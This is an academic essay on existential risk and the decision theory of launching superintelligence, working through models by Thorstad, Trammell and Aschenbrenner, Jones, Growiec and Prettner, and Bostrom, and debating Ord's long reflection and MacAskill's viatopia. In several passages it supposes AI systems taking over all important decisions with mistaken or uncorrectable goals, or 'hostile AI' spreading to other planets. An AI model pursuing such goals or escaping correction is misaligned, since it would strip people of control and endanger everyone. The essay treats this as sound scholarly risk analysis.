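The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing a danger is often no more important when the danger is greater. He uses a simple model, due to Ord, in which each century that humanity survives has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century.

If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

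V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four times as much as one century. At 0.1% per century, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

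The r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first cut raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future after it is shorter because the 20% risk returns in every later century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century of human life. That is a great deal, but far less than the value of the enormous populations in Bostrom's calculations.

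Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to reducing risk. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Faster growth makes safety more valuable, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as the assumed risk rises. If every century has the same value and people could cut the risk by 10% in all of them, the gain when r is 20% would be only about 0.56v.

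### The time of perils

These results change if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that many civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which technology gives them the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries with a risk of r each, followed by a much lower risk in every later century. Cutting the risk in the first century by f is then worth

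fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

where S is the value of a future that begins after the danger has passed. The first part is never more than v. The second can be very large, because it includes the chance of reaching a long and safe future. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
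| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

A long dangerous period removes most of the benefit of reducing risk this century, because humanity probably won't survive the rest of the period even if this century goes well. For the benefit to be large, the risk after the dangerous period also has to be extremely low. If that later risk were one in ten million per century and the dangerous period lasted two centuries, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth about 160,000v.

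This last figure is also the basis for a reply to Thorstad. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to such a short and decisive time of perils should still value the cut at about 1,600v, thousands of times more than in the simple model. Thorstad can answer that 1% is too high, but he would need to show that the chance is tiny. Doubts about the arguments for a time of perils don't show that.

Thorstad raises good doubts about whether the danger will end. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. He argues that uniting large nations would lead each decision-maker to care about at most about twenty times as many people, which would not reduce the risk nearly enough. This underrates unity, because a united world would also have fewer enemies to arm against. Space settlement would protect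 people from asteroids, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI could travel to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are many centuries away. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger.

### Whether richer societies become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more precise reason to expect a time of perils, which is that people buy more safety as they grow richer. Someone who struggles to afford food may accept a dangerous job, while a millionaire has more to lose and gains less from extra money. If whole societies behave like this, risk should first rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern the two economists call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

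In their main model, A is the level of technology, and a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people get. People give up the rest for safety. Consumption is A × x, and the risk each year is proportional to Aᵅ × xᵝ. In their example, α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves x to keep consumption constant, the risk halves, because 2 × ¼ = ½. A society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, but only if β is greater than α.

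Whether it becomes safe enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, further riches can do only a limited amount of good, so the planner spends enough on safety for the yearly risk to shrink exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, the risk eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years. The yearly risks then add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, and catastrophe is certain. The planner is free to put safety first, but she doesn't value the distant future enough to do so.

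In their example, the two economists set γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. The economists chose some of the inputs partly to make the curve clear, so these figures are not forecasts. But the example shows how growth can make people safer even when every new technology is dangerous by itself.

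Stopping would be worse in this model, because a society that stays forever at a level that carries some risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

### When faster growth makes things worse

That conclusion depends on protective measures keeping up with the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology but protection improves only with time, perhaps because institutions learn at their own pace. If danger grows like the square root of time and protection divides it by the square of time, humanity may survive forever. If faster technology makes the danger grow like time to the power 1.5 while protection improves as before, catastrophe becomes certain. Speeding up everything equally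 can therefore be safe when speeding up only the dangerous part is not. This is the reasoning behind differential development.

Transition risk also changes the result. Suppose that doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2 to the power ζ. Doubling the speed also halves the number of years, so the total risk is multiplied by 2 to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, each invention is equally dangerous at any speed, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, the total rises by about 41%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make faster growth safer even when ζ is above 1, but they admit that their model exaggerates this effect because it lets one safety measure protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases can do this, but safety equipment has to be bought for every laboratory.

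They also assume that somebody chooses the best policy for everyone. Thorstad objects that safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. A country with 5% of the world's people gets about 5% of the benefit from preventing extinction, so it will tend to spend far too little. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people give up for safety, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and safety measures that people adopt partly for other reasons.

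A society could become rich enough to pay for safety and still not do so, perhaps more because of rivalry than stinginess. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that the risk from advanced AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if the values of powerful AI systems become fixed before people recognise the danger, growing richer may not lead anyone to correct them.

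### What evidence would decide

Some of the disagreement is about things people can measure. Laboratories could record whether accidents per experiment rise when many experiments run at once, which would help to estimate ζ. Researchers could also measure how much a year of safety work reduces the danger from a particular technology. If the reduction is large, slowing that technology down is more likely to help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* likewise argues that the better pace for AI depends on how the risks behave and how productive safety research is.

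Economists can estimate γ from people's choices, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies as evidence that it is above 1. But those studies cover the incomes people have had so far, and γ might be different in a society a thousand times richer. It would also help to know whether countries spend a larger share of their income on safety as they grow richer, especially when they have dangerous rivals. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy may be an example. Climate change is slow and visible, though, and Thorstad notes that even there the response has been too slow to prevent serious harm.

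The world has gone about eighty years without a nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of avoiding war for that long would be 45% if the risk were 1% a year and 92% if it were 0.1%, so the outcome is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Detailed studies of near misses would be more informative, because they show how many safeguards failed each time.

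The largest values in Thorstad's model require a very low later risk, which no historical record could confirm. Two centuries without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the risk were one in ten million per century or one in a hundred. To tell which was true, people would have to understand why the danger had ended. They might, for example, have a defence that worked against every weapon anyone could build.

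## How much risk a better future would justify

A society with a defence like that could stay as it was and be safe for a very long time. If it wanted a much better future, though, it might have to give up some of that safety, for example by building machines far more intelligent than any person. How large a chance of extinction should it accept?

### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose the society has a single chance to gamble. If it wins, it reaches an ideal future, and if it loses, everyone dies. If it refuses, it stays as it is for good. With extinction at zero and p as the chance of losing, the gamble has the higher expected value when

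(1 − p) × ideal value > secure value, and therefore p < 1 − (secure value ÷ ideal value).

A secure society with 90% of the ideal's value should accept a risk of up to 10%. One with 50% should accept up to 50%, and one with only 1% should accept up to 99%, because it could gain far more than it could lose.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this consequence, so they prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They can't use the formula to persuade someone who would refuse that gamble, because they define value by gambles. To change her mind, they have to convince her that common-sense utopia, for instance, is far too small or mistreats digital minds. A total utilitarian can skip this step and work out the fraction by counting happy lives. But then the gamble is only as reasonable as total utilitarianism, and many people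 would see the gamble as a reason to doubt the theory.

In a real gamble, winning might not bring the ideal. Suppose the secure society is worth 50, and surviving the gamble gives a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise leaves people where they were. Survival is then worth 60 on average, so the largest acceptable risk falls from 50% to 1 − 50/60, or about 17%. Losing might also be worse than extinction. If winning is certain to bring the ideal but losing brings a future as bad as the ideal is good, the largest acceptable risk is 25%.

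### What waiting is worth

A society that can try later doesn't have to choose between gambling now and never gambling. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people launch it today, ten years of safety research would cut that to 10%, and other dangers carry a background risk of 0.1% a year. Launching now gives an 80% chance of success. Waiting gives

0.999¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 89%.

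The delay itself would lose almost none of the future's value, according to the figures in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", so someone who cares about everyone who might ever live should wait.

Several things could make waiting the worse choice. If the background risk were above about 1.2% a year, people would be more likely to die while waiting than to benefit from the research. The research could also fail, although at a background risk of 0.1% a year it would only need to reduce the danger from 20% to 19.2% to justify the wait. A more serious worry is that a pause might never end. If never launching is worth half as much as success, waiting is a mistake when the chance of a permanent halt is above about 23%. A less careful rival might also launch first. If the rival's version had a 40% chance of killing everyone, waiting would be worse if the chance of being overtaken were above about 31%.

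Waiting longer may be better still. If the launch risk keeps halving every ten years, the chance of success peaks at about 95% after about 38 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 1.4%. After that, another year of research lowers the launch risk by less than the background risk for that year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers for AI that matches humans at nearly everything. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

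### What wealth is worth compared with survival

Economists have asked how much risk people should accept to become much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the human race each year that society uses it. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. Using the AI for one more year is therefore worth the risk, because the expected loss is about 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%.

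As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. On Jones's figures, society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

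If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a risk of 2% a year, the first year puts 12% of a year's consumption at risk to gain 10%, and society should never switch it on. This is true for every value of γ that Jones tries. He describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", so how much the result changes from one to the other is more informative than either result.

When γ is above 1, wealth can raise anyone's wellbeing only up to a limit. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could provide. By the formula for a single gamble, she should accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even to become infinitely rich.

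Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one where AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI shares human goals, growth rises to 30% a year, and if it doesn't, everyone dies at once. They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year.

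| γ | Jones: total risk accepted when the AI can be switched off | Jones: largest single risk for unlimited wealth | Growiec and Prettner: largest single risk for 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | Anything short of certain death | 45% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 25% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 0.001% |

(The middle column and the 8% follow from Jones's formulas, though he doesn't give them himself.)

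The last two columns differ by a factor of more than ten thousand when γ is 2, because of an assumption that has little to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life at zero when someone consumes the bare minimum for survival. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year, which couldn't keep anybody alive. On this assumption, people today already have more than 99.99% of the wellbeing that wealth could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain. If the minimum were $500 a year, the same formulas would raise the acceptable risk when γ is 1.5 from 0.28% to about 6%, which is more than twenty times higher but still cautious.

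How much risk the planner accepts also depends on discounting. When γ is 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept even certain extinction, provided it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only about 0.3% of the total value. Bostrom and Ord would reject this, because they think nearly all the value of the future comes later than that.

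Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people should give up for safety. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year it would leave people only about seven years behind where they would have been. The result is good evidence that the world spends too little on AI safety if anything like that growth is coming, but weaker evidence about how much people should give up if it isn't.

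All these limits on acceptable risk concern gains in wealth. Jones finds that longer lives can justify more risk, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without making anyone richer, a person who valued each year equally should accept up to a 50% risk, whatever the value of γ. Jones concludes that large existential risks can become bearable if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes.

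### Why people now alive may want to hurry

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds his argument on this possibility. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves an analysis that includes all future people for another time. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves enormously.

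Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone were below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the same formula as before, with years of life in place of the value of a future. It is just as sensitive to the size of the gain. If superintelligence gave people only twenty extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

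Bostrom's results become more moderate when he assumes people can wait for safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it falls by a tenth every year, the best delay is eight months. If it falls by only a hundredth, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die before the research made much difference.

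The earlier example, in which ten years of research cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, shows how much depends on whose interests count. The table leaves out the small background risk for people now alive.

| Whose interests count | Launch now | Wait ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who might ever live (chance of success) | 80% | 89% |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's constant death rate (average years left) | 1,120 | 990 |
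| People now alive, at today's actual death rate (average years left) | 1,120 | 1,170 |
| A child certain to live another ten years | 1,120 | 1,270 |
| An 80-year-old with a 40% chance of living another ten years | 1,120 | 510 |

Bostrom's model favours launching now in this case, but mainly because it assumes people die at the same rate at every age. If that rate leaves people 40 years on average, 22% of them die in the first ten years. The real figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 8%, and waiting ten years is then slightly better than launching now, even for people now alive. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of delay. Even at the real death rate, though, a very long delay is bad for people now alive. Waiting 38 years would be best for humanity as a whole, but roughly a third of the people now alive would be dead by then, so on average they would do better with an immediate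 launch than with that wait.

The people who would die waiting are a tiny part of what is at stake if all future generations count, but a large part if only people now alive do. This is why Bostrom could argue for great patience in 2003 and for comparative haste in 2026 without contradicting himself. Neither paper gives his view of what to do all things considered, and he says the 2026 paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

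He also shows what would make existing people more patient. A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would help most, since people who already expect to live for centuries have less reason to hurry. People should also be more patient if each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. When he accounts for the likelihood that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, he often finds that the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

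Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways such a pause could go wrong. For example, it could start so early that people lose patience before it matters, lead to secret work in less careful countries, or begin as a temporary ban and become permanent. Several of these are versions of the reversals in the ten-year example. He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra testing, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only months apart, which isn't enough time for most of the delays in his tables.

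### Who may take the gamble

Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people should hope for the 60–40 gamble, but that does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

People impose some risks on one another without asking. An aeroplane might crash into a house whose owner never agreed to the flight, yet hardly anyone thinks the pilot wrongs her by flying over it. But that risk is minute, and the owner can usually fly too, so the example doesn't justify imposing a 10% chance of killing eight billion people. Jonas would forbid that gamble at almost any odds, because he ruled out risking humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement.

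Requiring everyone's consent can't be right either, because a single objector could then block any large project, including one that made everybody safer. Waiting also harms people. A woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could say that nobody asked her about the pause. Her complaint has some force, though it is weaker than that of someone killed by the launch if killing people is worse than failing to save them.

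The level of risk worth accepting differs from person to person. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Jones also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich ones, since extra consumption is worth more to them. But people may not want what this reasoning implies. Bostrom acknowledges that an old man may care more about his grandchildren than about living to 1,400. Haggstrom is 58, so on Bostrom's assumptions he has more to gain from haste than a child does, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls Bostrom's kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

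A public vote would be a fairer way to decide how much risk to accept than leaving the choice to whoever can build a superintelligence first. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. The danger also grows with the number of groups able to launch a superintelligence. If ten groups could, and each independently had a 10% chance of being reckless enough to do it, the chance that at least one would is about 65%.

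Selfishness has the same effect. Binder notes that people who value mainly their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, and warns that sharing safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a company would launch at any risk below 50%, and its system has a 60% chance of killing everyone. If the company receives a technique that cuts the risk to 40%, it will launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

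### Tiny chances of enormous value

As the ideal gets better, the acceptable risk approaches 100%. If the ideal were a million times as valuable as the secure society, the society should accept a 99.9999% chance of extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the ideal. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, success has infinite value when γ is 0.7 and AI brings growth of 30%, so the planner should build the AI at any risk below 100%.

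A value of γ above 1 limits how much wealth can do for each person, but it doesn't limit the number of people. In Jones's model the population is the same whether or not society uses the AI, so its size doesn't affect the calculation. Growiec and Prettner also assume that the choice doesn't affect population growth. If the AI made it possible to settle other galaxies and the population grew a millionfold, the total view would again justify a 99.9999% risk, however quickly each person's benefit from extra wealth shrank. Much of the economists' caution therefore depends on leaving out the kind of future that Bostrom once thought most important.

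One way to avoid the conclusion is to cap the value of a whole future. If no future can be worth more than ten times the secure society, nobody should ever accept a risk above 90%. But someone whose future is already close to the cap would refuse even a very small risk to save vast numbers of additional people from misery, if saving them could add hardly anything to the total.

Another option is to ignore chances below some level, such as one in a million. But a society that ignored ten thousand separate one-in-a-million chances of extinction would be ignoring a combined risk of about 1%.

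It is also hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose someone is certain to have a good future, and a stranger offers to make it ten times better in return for a 1% chance of losing everything. That seems a good trade. The stranger then keeps repeating the offer. If she accepts it a thousand times, her chance of having any future falls to about one in 23,000. Anyone who finds this absurd has to refuse at some point, even though each offer is as attractive as the one before.

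Every solution has strange consequences, so it would be unwise to stake humanity on one of them. But the problem is less pressing than it looks, because the formula gives the highest risk worth taking when the choice is between now and never. Even someone who would accept a 99% risk then should prefer to wait if waiting would lower the risk enough. In the earlier example, she would choose a 95% chance of success in 38 years over an 80% chance today. Enormous stakes are a reason for recklessness only when there is no safer way to reach the same future, and people who say there isn't one usually have little evidence.

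### Deciding on guesses

Nobody knows the probabilities that these calculations need. Growiec and Prettner call the published figures for p(doom), which run from zero to almost 100%, "guesstimates". To show how such figures might arise, they divide the danger into stages: powerful AI arrives, it takes over, and it either has the wrong goals from the start or can't correct its goals later. Assigning each of these four possibilities a probability of one half produces a p(doom) of 19%, but that number only reflects ignorance about each of them. Using 0.3 instead would give about 5%, and 0.7 about 45%.

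The models can be wrong as well as the inputs. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to study pauses in AI development. He later found that his code had selected options that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

Rough guesses are still better than refusing to estimate, since a society that does nothing has also made a choice. But great uncertainty is usually a reason to find out more before acting. Suppose a secure society is worth 50 and its ideal is worth 100. People think a technology is equally likely to have a 1% or an 80% chance of killing everyone. The average risk is 40.5%, below the 50% threshold, so gambling at once is worth 59.5 and beats staying put. If they could first learn which risk was the true one, they would launch only in the safer case. That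 plan is worth

0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 50 = 74.5,

so the information is worth 15 points, more than the gamble itself adds.

One version of Bostrom's model includes imperfect tests. A system's chance of failing each test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe, and people launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. The tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. That distinction doesn't matter to a society with half the value of its ideal, which would accept either risk, but it does matter to a society with 85% of the ideal's value, which should accept a 10% risk and refuse a 20% one.

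## Whether the choice of an ideal can wait until the danger has passed

A society can't tell whether it has 50% or 85% of its ideal's value without knowing what that ideal is. Nobody knows that yet, so Ord and MacAskill think humanity should first reach a safe position and commit to a final aim later. If this order works, nobody has to force a blueprint on others or risk everyone's lives for a future that people have barely examined.

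### Ord's three stages

In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches existential security, then holds a long reflection about what to aim for, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. *What is existential security*, a forum post, quotes the passages of *The Precipice* that explain the first stage. Ord wants people to deal with the immediate dangers and set up lasting safeguards, so that it becomes "almost impossible to fail". He expects this to take major changes in norms and institutions. Humanity would have to become more patient and prudent, and would need institutions that investigate and manage existential risk.

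The risk never has to reach zero, but Ord wants it to keep falling, because even a small constant risk adds up over time. If it started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90%.

The chance depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk fell at the same rate from Ord's present estimate of one in six, the chance would be only about 17%.

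The long reflection comes next. Its ultimate aim, Ord says in passages quoted by the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), is a final answer to which kind of future is best. People would look for moral truths, if there are any, or otherwise for the answer that an ideal process of reflection would lead them to. If even that produced no agreement, they would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. Ordinary life could go on in the meantime, as long as nobody risked a huge and permanent mistake.

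Ord guesses that the long reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* lists longer estimates, including tens of thousands of years and, from MacAskill, perhaps a million. The longer people wait, the safer they need to be while waiting. The table gives the chance of getting through the reflection if the risk stays constant.

| Length of the reflection | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 0.01% per century | Risk of 0.0001% per century |
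| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 years | 95% | 99.95% | Over 99.99% |
| 20,000 years | 13% | 98% | 99.98% |
| A million years | Practically zero | 37% | 99% |

A short period of reflection can be worthwhile even at the highest of these risks. Suppose that skipping the 500 years would remove the 5% risk entirely. Reflection would still be worth the risk if it raised the value of the surviving future from 10% to 10.6% of that of a best feasible future. But humanity would almost certainly not survive a million years of reflection at the same rate of risk.

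### Viatopia

MacAskill used to promote the long reflection alongside Ord, but in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) he treats it as only one form that viatopia might take. He compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

MacAskill's list of what such a society might need starts from Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, he suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds institutions that keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and are stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

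MacAskill describes a society that is good at making decisions, whereas a utopian describes the one people should end up with. MacAskill also wants more direction than Popper's piecemeal reform provides. As AI advances, people may have to choose between speeding it up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and more secure. He thinks that someone who only tackles the most urgent problem has no way to rank these options, and may favor quick gains over the distant future.

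The list is less neutral between ideals than it looks. Someone who hopes for a simple life close to nature has little use for great technological power, and even if she didn't use it, she would still be in danger from living among people who have it.

In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea. MacAskill answered that it is deliberately a framework but still rules some things out. For example, a utopian might build an AI that follows utilitarianism and hand the world over to it, which looks very bad from a viatopian perspective. This is a fair answer, but most of the difficulty lies in questions he has only begun to answer, including how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should have a share of it, and when to make the biggest decisions.

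Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill thought it was a great analogy. He said that about 40 people spent three months in a room working on the American constitution, and agreed on procedures that left later generations free to argue and experiment. But the same men barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that rule before then. Enslaved people took no part in the convention. So a procedure that leaves most questions open can still protect a terrible practice, depending on who writes it.

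### Protecting a potential that nobody has defined

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's plan to secure humanity first and choose an ideal later is circular. Ord defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, but he wants people to wait until the long reflection to work out what that potential is. They would therefore have to remove the threats before they knew what was under threat, and they couldn't tell when they had reached existential security.

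Ord counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe if people return permanently to life without agriculture. Cremer and Kemp object that he never explains why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might see nothing terrible in a long future without industry. Ord also warns of "desired dystopias", such as a society that renounces all further technological progress. He can call that a dystopia only if he already has some view about what people should want.

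Cremer and Kemp also argue that people can't reduce the risks without choosing between values. Transhumanists see slowing technology down as a threat to humanity's potential, while other people see speeding it up as the threat. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet Cremer and Kemp point out that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Someone who had never wanted advanced AI would probably choose differently. Even keeping options open requires a value judgement, because nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia, and people disagree about which societies are dystopias.

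As a last objection, Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" refers to in Ord's claim that if humanity gets to safety, "we will have time to think". *Reading List Preview* points out that Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part. It also raises the concern that those who do the reflecting may decide that others disagree only because they haven't thought hard enough, and may lose sympathy for them.

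Cremer and Kemp would rather start their democratic deliberation now than wait for a long reflection. They cite research by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. This is a good reason to consult widely about how a pandemic might spread, but a weaker reason to consult widely about ideals, because the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on what counts as a better solution. Everyone has to live with whichever ideal is chosen, and that is a stronger reason to include them all.

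### Where agreement ends

Cremer and Kemp concede part of the reply to their circularity objection. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could destroy many futures that people consider good. A student who can't choose between medicine and music still knows that a severe brain injury would ruin both plans. People can likewise recognise an event that would ruin every ideal they are considering.

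The table shows whether three people with different values would each regard an outcome as a catastrophe if it were permanent.

| Outcome | Total utilitarian | Someone who wants human nature preserved | Someone who counts only people who will exist anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A war kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cruel dictatorship rules the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone freely stops having children | Yes | Yes | No, if the last generation lives well |
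| A fair society gives up new technology | Yes | No | Only if they would otherwise live much longer |
| Happy digital minds peacefully replace humans | No | Yes | No, if nobody suffers by it |

All three can work together against nuclear war, engineered diseases and tyranny, which is much of what people who worry about existential risk want to do. So the circularity is no reason to put off that work. But existential security in Ord's sense also covers the fourth row, where the three would work against one another.

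People with conflicting values could still agree on many temporary measures. Suppose one person thinks humanity must never redesign human nature, and another thinks a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe. If the second person cares about the next billion years, she loses hardly anything from a fifty-year ban, and the first gets fifty years to persuade people. This is probably the best answer to Cremer and Kemp's point about conflicting values, though it works badly for people who might have benefited from the technology but will die during the ban.

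It also doesn't cover the lasting safeguards that Ord wants. If later generations can easily repeal a safeguard, they may do so by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were 1% each century, the safeguard would probably not last through a reflection of 20,000 years. If later generations can't repeal it, today's generation has already settled part of the future. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker) and *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) criticise the proposal. According to the EA Forum's summary of the objection, nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and the enhancement of minds, which people were supposed to leave for the reflection.

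A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by present human values, so he has little reason to like a process designed for that purpose. This may explain why he dislikes the idea so much, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Viatopia is less exposed to it, because low risk is only one of its features and people could reflect while they were still making themselves safer. But they would then be making some large moral choices while still in danger, which Ord hoped to avoid.

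### Who would enforce the wait

People may also have to build dangerous technology before the reflection can begin. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 post by Larks, quotes MacAskill describing the reflection as a time of "far greater technological power than we have now", including vast intelligence. On that picture, humanity would face the risks of advanced AI before choosing its ideal, so waiting to choose would protect people from committing to the wrong ideal but not from those risks.

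Competition makes any wait hard to maintain. Suppose 100 groups can send out probes to settle other stars, and all have agreed to wait 500 years. The odds that nobody launches are better than even only if each group's chance of launching stays below about one in 72,000 a year. Some authority would probably have to watch them all, and people under that much supervision may not feel free to argue about whether the authority is right.

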